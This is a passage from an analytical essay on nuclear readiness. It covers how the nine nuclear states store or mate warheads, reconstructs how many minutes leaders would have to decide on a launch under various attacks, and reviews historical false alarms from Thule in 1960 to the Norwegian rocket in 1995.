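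The Pentagon predicted in 2024 that China would have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, many of them at higher readiness. Its 2025 report kept that forecast but found that production had slowed. Older American forecasts were too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, when the Pentagon's count was in the low 200s. Those errors are a reason for caution about the 2030 forecast, but anyone can now see the silos in satellite images.

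### India

Analysts have long assumed that India stores its roughly 190 warheads separately from their launchers in peacetime. Kristensen and Korda now think this may be changing, because India has started putting missiles in canisters and its submarines have begun deterrent patrols.

A canister is a sealed tube that protects a missile in storage and on the road and also serves as its launch tube. Crews can fire from it with little preparation, but fitting a warhead afterwards would require opening the tube, which defeats much of its purpose. Canisters therefore make most sense if the warhead is already on the missile when the crew seals the tube. This is an inference from the hardware, and India could still load canisters with unarmed missiles and accept the extra work of arming them in a crisis. The SIPRI estimate reflects that doubt, since it counts no land-based Indian warheads as deployed.

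All 12 of India's deployed warheads in the estimate are on one submarine, the *Arihant*. Its four launch tubes can hold up to 12 small K-15 missiles with a range of about 700 kilometres. A submarine on patrol cannot collect its warheads after an attack on its home port, so it must carry them to be a useful deterrent. But the patrols are occasional, and Kristensen and Korda say only that India "may have started" to send warheads on them. When the *Arihant* is in port, India may well have no mated warheads.

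India's number of mated warheads could rise soon. India is equipping its other three submarines to carry the K-4, a missile with a range of about 3,500 kilometres that probably needs more tests. Those submarines have 20 launch tubes in total, so with one warhead per missile they could carry as many as 20 more mated warheads if all three were at sea.

Such estimates tend to lose their caveats when others repeat them. The Wire (2026), an Indian news site, treated as its key point on India SIPRI's statement that India and China "may now occasionally deploy" a few warheads on missiles in peacetime. A few lines later, the article describes both countries as having adopted the practice.

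India's published doctrine rules out using nuclear weapons first but allows a nuclear response to a major chemical or biological attack. A warhead on a patrolling submarine fits that policy, because the submarine can survive a first strike and retaliate later. India has far less reason to keep land-based missiles ready to fire within minutes if it intends to absorb an attack before responding.

### Pakistan and Israel

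Pakistan has about 170 warheads, and Kristensen and Korda state without qualification that it stores them separately from their launchers. It has no nuclear missile in service at sea yet, so it does not face the problem of keeping warheads and missiles apart on a submarine. Unlike China and India, Pakistan has not promised to avoid using nuclear weapons first.

Pakistan's short-range missiles are the hardest to reconcile with separate storage. Pakistan has an estimated 24 launchers for the Nasr, which has a range of only about 70 kilometres, and ten for the Abdali, which has a range of 200 kilometres. A Nasr launcher and its warhead both have to be close to the front to be used against an advancing army. Commanders might therefore want warheads out of storage early in a conventional war, before roads and bases come under attack. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that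 analysts believe have nuclear missions. Even if no warheads are stored there, strikes on such bases could interfere with mating and give Pakistan a reason to start it sooner next time.

Hardly any of this is known for Israel. The government neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and SIPRI's figure of 90 warheads is an estimate made without official data. Kristensen and Korda assign 50 warheads to ballistic missiles, 30 to aircraft and 10 to cruise missiles on submarines, and they assume that Israel stores all of the warheads separately from their launchers. This assumption is weakest for the submarines, because if Israel ever sends nuclear cruise missiles to sea as a deterrent, it will face the same choice as India and will presumably have to send the warheads too.

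### North Korea

North Korea has probably assembled about 60 warheads and may have enough material for at least 90. Kristensen and Korda count none of the assembled warheads as deployed and find no public evidence that the country has an operational nuclear warhead for an intercontinental missile. Its readiness to strike South Korea or Japan is therefore a separate matter from its readiness to strike the United States.

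In September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law that gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear weapons. The law provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike, following a plan made in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the command system. It also allows nuclear use when an attack on the country appears imminent.

"Automatic" could mean a machine that fires by itself or standing orders that officers carry out if they lose contact with Kim. The purpose is presumably to persuade South Korea and the United States that killing him would not prevent a nuclear response.

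That threat is hard to reconcile with strict separate storage. If an attack cut off the leadership, someone else would have to be able to release the warheads, move them, fit them and launch, possibly while the stores were also under attack. For the law to work as written, North Korea would need to keep some warheads with its launch units, at least in a crisis, or let local commanders take them out of storage. Either arrangement would weaken the protection separate storage gives against unauthorised or mistaken use. The law may instead be mainly a threat that the forces cannot carry out.

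North Korea's missiles are becoming quicker to use. Crews usually have to load liquid fuel into the older missiles before launch, while the Hwasong-18 and Hwasong-19 intercontinental missiles and several shorter-range types use solid fuel. This removes a preparation step that satellites might have seen, but it makes little difference if the warhead is still stored elsewhere.

### Russia's stored warheads

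Russia probably has the most de-mated warheads, and it also has one of the two largest forces on high alert. Kristensen and Korda estimate it has 1,794 non-strategic warheads in storage, far more than the combined stockpiles of China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The navy has 767 of them, the air force 488 and the army 232, and the other 307 are for air, coastal and missile defence. The Russian government and Western intelligence services both say Russia keeps these warheads apart from their launchers in normal times. Most of the launchers can also fire conventional weapons.

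Separation works here much as it does in China or Pakistan. A commander with an Iskander missile near the front cannot use a nuclear warhead until someone brings it. But some storage sites are close to operational bases, so the journey may be short. An adversary who sees a convoy leave a Russian depot also has the same problem of judging whether an attack is coming.

Belarus shows how little outsiders can learn about what a storage site holds. Its president, Alexander Lukashenko, claimed in December 2024 that dozens of Russian nuclear weapons were in the country. Satellite images of a depot near Asipovichy show several layers of fencing, a rail transfer point, air defence positions and other features typical of nuclear storage. As of January 2026, no public image had shown conclusively that warheads were inside.

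### The nine states compared

The table below counts warheads on missiles, including those on submarines in port, so the totals for the United States and Russia are larger than the number their crews could fire within minutes. None of the five states in this section publishes how much notice its forces need to fire, so their times are inferred from the steps described above. Among those five, Kristensen and colleagues are most confident about China, but their confidence rating covers each force estimate as a whole. Confidence about readiness alone should be lower in every row.

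| State | Warheads mated in peacetime | Likely time to fire | Declared launch policy | Confidence in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 1,370 | Minutes for silos and some submarines; hours or days for bombers | May launch under attack, but need not | High for silos, medium for submarines |
| Russia | About 1,596 | Minutes for silos and submarines on alert; hours or days for bombers; longer than minutes for stored non-strategic warheads | May respond to reliable data on a missile launch | Medium |
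| United Kingdom | About 40 at sea; up to 120 on three submarines | Officially several days, last confirmed in 2025 | Deliberately ambiguous | Medium |
| France | Up to 240, on submarine missiles | No official figure; probably minutes for a small number | Defence of vital interests; first use not ruled out | Medium |
| China | Up to 34 | Hours to days for most; perhaps minutes for any that are mated | No first use; counterstrike after a nuclear attack | Low for the number mated |
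| India | Up to about 12, on one submarine | Hours to days for most | No first use, with an exception for chemical or biological attack | Low |
| Pakistan | None | Hours to days | First use not ruled out | Low |
| North Korea | Probably none | Unknown; hours or more if warheads are in storage | Automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system; first use allowed | Very low |
| Israel | Probably none | Unknown; hours or more if warheads are in storage | Neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons | Very low |

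*Source for the warhead numbers: Kristensen and Korda.*

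## Reconstructed timelines: how many minutes a leader has

Published estimates of how long an American president would have to consider a launch on warning run from two minutes to about ten. Nobody can time the real procedure from outside government, so analysts start with the flight time of the attacking missiles and take away everything else that has to happen before impact. Written out step by step, the earlier formula $D = F - W - L$ becomes:

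$$D = F - (w_{\text{detect}} + w_{\text{assess}} + w_{\text{brief}}) - (l_{\text{order}} + l_{\text{fire}} + l_{\text{clear}})$$

The *w* terms are the time it takes sensors to detect the launch, staff to judge whether it is an attack, and officers to reach and brief the leader. The *l* terms are the time it takes to authenticate and send the order, fire the missiles, and get them far enough from their silos to escape the incoming warheads. If a state keeps its warheads in storage, the preparation time *P* is also subtracted.

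### Where the figures come from

Most published figures for American launch procedure originate with Bruce Blair, who was a launch officer for Minuteman missiles from 1972 to 1974. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with him, he later wrote a highly classified analysis of nuclear command systems for a congressional research office. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out a minute-by-minute schedule for a Russian missile attack.

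The physicists Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003) independently calculated missile flight times and radar detection from first principles in *Early Warning in South Asia*. But they took their account of American and Russian procedure from Blair's earlier books, which drew partly on interviews with former officers of the warning command. Their agreement with him on procedure therefore adds little evidence that he is right.

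Official documents give less detail. The National Security Archive (2019) released a declassified 1975 report by the research institute RAND in which Minuteman missiles reach high altitude "about seven minutes" after a president's decision. In 2018 Congress ordered a federally funded research centre to study presidential decision time. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) describes the tightest window only as "a limited number of minutes" and leaves some operational details to a classified annex.

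| Step, for a missile from Russia to the United States | Minutes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | 27–30 | Blair; Mian and colleagues |
| Detection by satellite | 0.5–1 | Mian and colleagues; Blair |
| Assessment by warning staff | About 3 | Blair; Mian and colleagues |
| Reaching and briefing the president | Up to 6 | Blair |
| Authenticating and sending the order | 2–3 | Mian and colleagues; Blair |
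| Crew checks and firing | 2–3 | Blair; Mian and colleagues |
| Launching the whole salvo and getting clear | Up to 5 | Blair |

### An intercontinental missile and the "six or seven minutes"

In Blair's schedule, a satellite detects the launch after one minute. By the fourth minute, warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence in the threat. If confidence is medium or high, reaching the president and any available advisers may take until the ninth minute. The head of Strategic Command then has about a minute to brief the president on the options, including the civilian deaths each would cause in Russia.

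The president deliberates from the tenth minute to the seventeenth. The order goes out by the twentieth, the crews are ready to fire by the twenty-second, and the missiles then leave their silos over five minutes. Russian warheads begin to explode between the twenty-seventh and thirtieth minutes, so with the earliest impact:

$$D = 27 - 10 - 10 = 7$$

This is probably the best published basis for the often quoted six or seven minutes (Reagan said six). Small changes in the inputs change the result considerably. If the warheads arrive at 30 minutes and *L* is RAND's seven minutes instead of Blair's ten, the president has 13 minutes. The two figures for *L* may even describe the same procedure. In Blair's account, the first missile launches about five minutes after the decision and would need perhaps two more to climb, a total of seven, while his ten minutes run until the last missile has launched.

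Assessment can also take longer than allowed. Mian and colleagues describe a 1980 alarm in which the warning command took eight minutes, instead of the required three, to establish that there was no attack. Those five extra minutes would cut Blair's seven minutes to two. Nonproliferation researcher Jeffrey Lewis reaches a similar figure in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, giving the president "at best 2-3 minutes" to weigh the options.

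The estimates differ partly because they start counting at different points. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimates less than ten minutes, including time to absorb the information and review the options. Blair, quoted in The Japan Times (2017), put the limit at ten minutes. His later schedule gives 8 to 13 minutes, counted from when the president first hears of the attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit group, gets as much as 28 minutes by subtracting only a two-minute firing process from a thirty-minute flight, so its figure has to cover the warning as well as the decision.

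The deadline is also less sharp than it looks when given as a single number. If 400 missiles left their silos at an even rate over five minutes and the president decided one minute late, about 80 would still be in the ground when the first warheads arrived. Losing them would be serious, but the rest of the force would already have launched.

Chambers and colleagues object to accounts, including one of Blair's, that treat the process as a fixed sequence from warning to launch. They say officials go back and forth between assessing the attack and developing options, so time spent on one does not always reduce the time for the other. Blair's own schedule has some overlap, since ground radars detect the missiles between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, while the president is deliberating. A president who used all seven minutes would have radar confirmation for at least the last two, but one who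 decided immediately might have none.

Six or seven minutes is therefore a fair estimate for a massive Russian attack if the warning staff are confident within four minutes and the president is easy to reach. It is not a measurement, and it does not apply to other attacks. Assessment and briefing look like the terms in the equation that software could change most, since it cannot change a missile's flight time.

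Russian launch procedure may give leaders less time to decide than American procedure does, although missile flight times are the same. In Blair's reconstruction, which Mian and colleagues summarise, the political and military leaders confer four to six minutes after a launch and then have three minutes to approve or refuse a response. Sending the order takes another two or three minutes, and the missiles may need up to eight more to leave their silos. The whole sequence lasts about 20 minutes, ten less than the flight of an intercontinental missile from the United States. A Russian president willing to risk using that margin could deliberate for 13 minutes instead of three. However, Blair published this account in 1995, and less is known about Russian procedure than about American.

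### A submarine missile fired close to the coast

A missile launched from a submarine can have a shorter flight because the submarine can get closer to the target. Mian and colleagues give a flight time of 10 to 15 minutes for submarine missiles. Lewis, in *Night of Murder*, gives about ten minutes for a submarine missile fired at the United States on a depressed trajectory, which is lower and flatter than usual.

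Suppose everything else goes as fast as the published figures allow. The president hears of the attack after four minutes, and silo missiles need only the seven minutes in the RAND report to get away. A 15-minute flight then leaves four minutes for the briefing and the decision together:

$$D = 15 - 4 - 7 = 4$$

With a ten-minute flight, the result is minus one minute. At Blair's normal pace, the briefing ends in the tenth minute, so *D* is negative for both flights and the president could not launch the threatened missiles in time.

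A leader's decision time depends heavily on the submarine missile's target. If it hits Washington after ten minutes, the silo force survives for perhaps another 20 minutes, until the missiles from Russia arrive, but the person authorised to use it may be dead. Chambers and colleagues call an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time. A successor would have to establish that he or she was in charge and then go through the same briefing. Blair expected Strategic Command's headquarters near Omaha to send the order if the Pentagon's command centre had been destroyed.

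American planners saw the danger early. A 1968 history of Strategic Air Command, which the National Security Archive has published in part, suggested that firing on warning was the best military response to submarine strikes on missile sites. That response would have left leaders little time to decide, as the figures above show.

In *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, Gronlund and Wright (1992) found that American and ex-Soviet submarine missiles of the day could hit bomber bases up to about 2,000 kilometres away, and possibly 3,000, on depressed trajectories. The flatter path made the missiles less accurate, and they would have needed manoeuvrable warheads to destroy hardened targets. The fastest submarine attack was therefore better suited to catching bombers on the ground than to destroying silos, though newer missiles may do better.

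Blair thought that stealthy Russian cruise missiles launched from submarines off the American coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets. A leader would then have no time to decide before impact, however long the flight lasted.

### A missile between India and Pakistan

The Pakistani air base at Sargodha is 581 kilometres from New Delhi, about 7 per cent of a typical range between Russia and the United States. The flight takes much more than 7 per cent of the time, because a missile with a shorter distance to cover also flies more slowly. For the unpowered part of a short flight on the most efficient path, Mian and colleagues derive:

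$$T \approx \frac{2R}{v_e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{R}}$$

Here *d* is the distance, *R* is the Earth's radius (about 6,370 kilometres) and $v_e$ is the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity (11.18 kilometres per second). The formula gives just under six minutes for a flight from Sargodha to New Delhi. Adding a minute for the powered climb and another for re-entry brings the total to about eight. A missile flying 2,000 kilometres, from near Karachi to the southern tip of India, would take 13 minutes.

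A depressed trajectory is much quicker. In the same authors' numerical model, a missile on this path covers 611 kilometres in 312 seconds. The model includes an Israeli-built Green Pine radar, a type that India had bought, at an air base 437 kilometres from the launch site. The Earth's curvature hides the missile from the radar until about 87 seconds after launch, when it reaches a height of 30 kilometres. Operators need roughly another 20 seconds of tracking to tell where it is going. Warning therefore comes about 110 seconds after launch, which leaves about 200 seconds before impact.

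That is too little time even at American launch speed. Sending an order and firing would take about 300 seconds by Mian and colleagues' figures for the United States, so *D* is about minus 100 seconds. For the slower, eight-minute flight, *D* is about plus 70 seconds, before subtracting any time for a briefing or for the missiles to get clear. Both calculations assume that warheads are already fitted to the missiles, which analysts do not think is Pakistan's normal practice. Mian and colleagues concluded that any response launched before impact would have to be "predetermined and automatic".

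According to Lewis, a Pakistani Shaheen missile would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes, and an Indian Pralay would reach Islamabad in less than six. He thinks it extremely unlikely that a warning would reach either prime minister before the missile did. Mian and colleagues estimated that satellites would detect a launch only half a minute to a minute before radar did, whereas over intercontinental distances satellites gain several minutes.

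An accident in March 2022 provided a rare timing from a real event. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* reconstructs how Pakistan's air force detected an Indian missile 104 kilometres inside India and tracked it for six minutes and 46 seconds until it crashed in Pakistan. The missile first flew south-west, then turned north-west towards the border, which it crossed with less than four minutes of flight remaining. Pakistan detected it about three minutes before it crossed the border, but for part of that time its operators could not have known where the missile would go.

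War could delay the warning further. Ganguly and Warren (2025) expect India to attack Pakistani air defences early in a future conflict, having learned in May 2025 what those defences can do. They warn that such strikes may weaken Pakistan's early warning of a nuclear attack. That would increase *W* in the equation just when Pakistan's leaders had most reason to fear such an attack.

### China

The Pentagon's figures for China, as Erickson relays them, cover only the start of the sequence. By these figures, China can detect a launch within about 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then probably confirm the attack from thousands of kilometres away. If the three to four minutes are counted from launch, China is about as fast as the United States in Blair's schedule. If they are counted from detection, the alert arrives up to five and a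 half minutes after launch.

Published figures do not show how long it would take to brief Xi Jinping and complete the other steps after a command centre receives an alert. As an illustration using American values for those steps, if a missile's flight lasts 30 minutes, the briefing ends in the tenth minute and firing takes seven to ten minutes, Chinese leaders would have 10 to 13 minutes to decide. This also assumes that warheads are already on the missiles, which is doubtful in peacetime for nearly all of China's force. An American submarine in the western Pacific could cut the flight to 10 or 15 minutes and remove most or all of the time to decide.

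### Flatter trajectories and hypersonic missiles

Hypersonic weapons fly through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way. Intercontinental ballistic missiles already travel at similar speeds, so it was always doubtful that hypersonic weapons would cover long distances in a fraction of the time, as their supporters have claimed. Supporters have also claimed that early-warning systems can hardly see them.

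In *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, Tracy and Wright (2021) tested both claims for a glider, which coasts unpowered through the upper atmosphere after a large rocket accelerates it. They simulated launching a glider and a ballistic warhead of equal mass on identical rockets. The glider arrived modestly sooner than a warhead on the usual high arc, because its path was shorter, but later than a warhead on a depressed trajectory, because air resistance slowed it. A glider that starts at six kilometres per second loses half its speed over 6,000 kilometres. Adding a manoeuvring warhead to the depressed ballistic missile saved only another 15 to 30 seconds.

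The defender loses a little time if a glider replaces a missile that would have flown the usual arc, but none if the attacker could already use depressed trajectories. A depressed trajectory reduces a missile's range, though. In the South Asian model, the same missile reached 1,082 kilometres on its longest-range path but only 611 on its quickest one.

Gliders matter mainly because ground radars detect them late. A ballistic missile on the usual arc climbs more than 1,000 kilometres, where a distant radar can detect it. A glider stays below about 50 kilometres, so the horizon hides it until it is within a few hundred kilometres of the radar. At three kilometres per second, it would cover the last 400 kilometres in a little over two minutes. In Blair's schedule, radars confirm an ordinary attack at least 12 minutes before impact, while the president is still deliberating. They would confirm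 a glider attack too late for the president to order a launch.

Satellites would still give the first warning because they detect the rocket at launch. Tracy and Wright calculated that the older American satellites could also follow the hot glider for its first 19 minutes, about three quarters of its maximum range. Newer satellites could probably follow it almost to the end, although Tracy and Wright had to estimate their sensitivity from public sources. A glider therefore hardly changes *F* or the moment of detection, but the president would lose an independent check by a different kind of sensor. Warning staff would also be less sure of the target because the glider can turn. The president might have the same seven minutes but less reason to trust the warning.

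Tracy and Wright's flight model gives an experimental glider a maximum range of 7,630 kilometres, close to the 7,500 kilometres found in earlier work by others on the same glider. The model applies to intercontinental distances. Small savings in flight time matter more between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, where an ordinary missile needs only eight minutes.

### Leaders without a deadline

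In Blair's schedule, American submarines begin to fire 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads have exploded. Bombers need eight to twelve hours. The seven-minute deadline therefore exists only because of the 400 warheads in silos. A president who let it pass might lose all of them but would still have some 720 to 900 on the submarines at sea.

Chambers and colleagues reach much the same conclusion after 33 interviews with current and former officials and other specialists. They consider submarines on patrol highly survivable with current technology, and they think an attack on a few silos would create little pressure to fire quickly because hundreds of other missiles would remain. They see heavy pressure to fire within minutes only in a massive strike that looked likely to succeed, a scenario they call extremely unlikely. They add that American policy under several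 administrations has been not to rely on launching on warning.

Britain and France have no silos, so their leaders face no deadline as long as a submarine survives at sea. Leaders who plan to ride out an attack have no deadline either. Flight times between India and Pakistan are so short that leaders there who cannot decide within 200 seconds must either wait for the explosions or arrange an automatic response beforehand.

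Surviving weapons are of no use if nobody can order them to fire. Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that a president who feared for the command system, or for his or her own life, might feel pressed to act even with submarines safe at sea. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, wanted the United States to give up launch on warning and build a command system that could work during and after an attack. Chambers and colleagues also want a more survivable command system but would keep the option to launch promptly, because an attacker who cannot be sure of hitting the missiles in their silos has less reason to try. They and Blair disagree about deterrence, but both accept that a leader can wait if the submarines and the means of commanding them survive.

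A president with survivable forces can still face time pressure. Chambers and colleagues expect that if an enemy had already used a nuclear weapon in a regional war, a president might feel pushed to respond within hours or a few days, before the military position worsened or allies lost confidence. A president who believed that an enemy was about to fire might also consider destroying the enemy's missiles first, with minutes or hours to decide. That deadline would depend on the enemy's preparations, so the safety of the president's own submarines would not extend it.

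## The historical record: false alarms and crisis alerts

Between January 1979 and June 1980, American warning officers held 147 conference calls about possible missile threats to North America, or about two a week. None of the threats was an attack. US Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) published the count in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* after the Senate Armed Services Committee asked them to investigate a run of false alarms. Their report and the White House and Pentagon memos that archives have since released make this by far the best documented period of false alarms.

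### How often alarms reached senior officers

The United States had three levels of conference for dealing with a possible missile attack. In a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts compared what their screens showed. If an attack seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officials, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but by October 1980 nobody had called one.

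| Period | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978, to 21 June | – | – | 3 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980, to 30 June | 2,159 | 69 | 2 |

*Sources: Hart and Goldwater; for 1978, a White House memo by William Odom.*

Most of the routine calls happened because satellites detect heat, and things other than missiles give off similar heat. Staff also held routine calls when they moved or reconfigured a sensor. The number of calls about possible threats rose from 78 in 1979 to an annual rate of 138 in early 1980, but Hart and Goldwater give no reason. Counts of calls are a poor measure of danger, but people who build probability models have little else to use as an alarm rate.

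Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined several of the higher-level calls. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) describes a seven-minute call that ended when the warning command found a computer error at a radar site. On 3 October 1979 the Pentagon rang him at four in the morning. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defence secretary but decided not to because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

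Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". He could have put the president on the line instantly, but the data were too uncertain for a confident decision. Two days later, in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, he wrote that the cause of the alarm was still unknown and that a falling Soviet space object now seemed less likely. Hart and Goldwater nevertheless attribute the alarm to a rocket body about to fall out of orbit, but do not explain how this was established.

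### The moon over Greenland, October 1960

The early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland had been in initial operation for four days when it produced a false alarm on 5 October 1960. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an Air Force study, the site had four radars that scanned for objects but no tracking radar, which was supposed to reduce false alarms. Construction of one began that month.

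The official account of the alarm, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, is only a few sentences long. It reports that echoes from the moon appeared in one of the radar's beams and that staff took them for a possible missile threat. But the system predicted no points of impact, so both NORAD (the joint US-Canadian warning command) and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false. The account does not record how long the two commands took to decide this.

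Other versions are more dramatic and disagree with one another. A press clipping in CIA files, *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*, mentions a signal of one missile. Time described a television re-creation that showed more than a hundred objects, and Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* puts the number at nearly a thousand. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, repeats the often quoted claim that the radar was 99.9 per cent certain, but warns that sources differ on whether officers were calm or close to panic. The official history contains none of these numbers.

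Officers also had more time to catch a mistake in those years. The warning was mainly used to get bombers off the ground, and bombers can turn back. The clipping describes a later false signal that sent crews to their runways. If they had taken off, they would have returned unless they received a further order, and leaders would have had at least two hours to check the alarm.

### Test data in November 1979

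On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed in less than a minute that something was wrong, according to a report to President Carter from Harold Brown, the defence secretary, in the White House file *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The officers received data from the satellites and some radars that did not pass through NORAD's computers. Those sensors were working normally and showed no missiles. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in under six minutes.

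By then some aircraft were in the air. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any of them to do so. But the Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes, and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, also writes of a full alert. Brown had a motive to reassure the president, but his report is probably the better evidence because it is specific and he wrote it within two weeks.

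According to the National Security Archive, software for testing the computers had somehow moved into the live display. The Archive calls the popular explanation, that a technician loaded the wrong training tape, a distortion. After four months of investigation, General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger 1980). NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests but was refused for lack of funds.

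The false alarm also worried the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials replied three weeks later that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. After the next alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction. A US defence official could say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

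### A faulty chip in June 1980

The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives the sequence. Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles and then 200. Within two minutes the command had sent crews to their bombers to start the engines. After six minutes the display showed 2,020 missiles, and after twelve the Pentagon's screens began to show 200. Soon they showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly landed.

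Hart and Goldwater trace the numbers to a chip in the equipment that formatted NORAD's messages for transmission. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the missile counts. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so staff there could not see what they were sending to everyone else.

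Officers rejected the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and each command post was seeing something different. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) says they recognised the error within two or three minutes.

The threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display. The duty officer at the Pentagon had called it partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under the standing procedure, the conference also prompted an airborne command post in the Pacific to prepare for take-off. The aircraft left the ground after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

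Three days later the fault came back while NORAD was running the equipment in the same configuration to find the cause. A software change meant to catch the error failed, and bomber crews started their engines again. This time the alert lasted 17 minutes, and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that officers resolved it without a threat assessment conference. Strategic Air Command then told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. This check makes a mistaken alert less likely but uses some of the little time bombers have to escape.

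The best-known story about these alarms may combine two of them. In his memoirs Robert Gates, later defence secretary, described how Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from ringing the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour and the missile counts fit June better, but Gates attributes the alarm to an exercise tape, which was the cause in November.

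Assessments differ on how close the United States came to launching. Hart and Goldwater concluded that it was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war, and a commentator for Warrior Maven, a defence website, cites their report to argue that talk of a near miss is greatly exaggerated. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, objects that a Soviet missile test at the same moment, or a serious crisis, could have led to a more dangerous response. The views only partly conflict, because the senators were judging what happened, while Sagan was considering how much worse it could have been. Brown was also more worried in private than the public view suggested. He told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers, and he worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

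The repairs took years. NORAD built a separate test facility and changed its message formats, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a GAO audit for Congress. GAO's 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, said the system still used incompatible computers.

### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre when satellites reported an American missile launch. The number of reported missiles rose to five (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm because he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles and no radar had confirmed the launches. The usual explanation is that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

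According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Man Who Saved the World*, Petrov's decision may have prevented an all-out nuclear war. This popular conclusion assumes the Soviet Union was ready to launch on a satellite warning. The analyst Pavel Podvig rejects that assumption on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022). He writes that Soviet planners expected to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. As far as Podvig knows, Petrov never claimed to have saved the world.

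Podvig's argument is not fully conclusive, because in Blair's reconstruction of Russian procedure leaders decide within minutes of a launch, although that reconstruction may describe a later system. But even if the Soviet Union was prepared to launch on warning, Petrov would not have made the decision to launch. His superiors, the radar crews and the political leadership would all have had a chance to doubt the report.

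The Soviet leadership might have been inclined to believe a false alarm. The National Security Archive (2018) published a 1981 speech in which the head of the KGB said his service's main objective was to detect preparations for a nuclear strike. Other documents in the collection show that in 1983 senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike, to varying degrees.

No Soviet file comparable to Brown's memos is public, and the story of that night depends heavily on recollections from years later. The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) dates the story's popularity in the Western media to 1993. It is reasonable to believe that Petrov judged the alarm correctly, but much less certain that a different judgement would have led to war.

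### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. A Russian radar detected it, and its early flight resembled that of a submarine-launched missile. Norway had notified Russia weeks before, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. Within minutes the Russians could see that the rocket was heading away from their territory.

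President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Switching on the briefcase connects the leader to the command system but does not show that he considered firing, although some accounts treat this as the closest any leader has come to ordering a launch by mistake. Yeltsin also had reason to look in command, as his army was doing badly in Chechnya. Russia has not published a minute-by-minute record, so outsiders cannot tell how much time he had left to decide when the alarm ended.

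### Alerts raised on purpose

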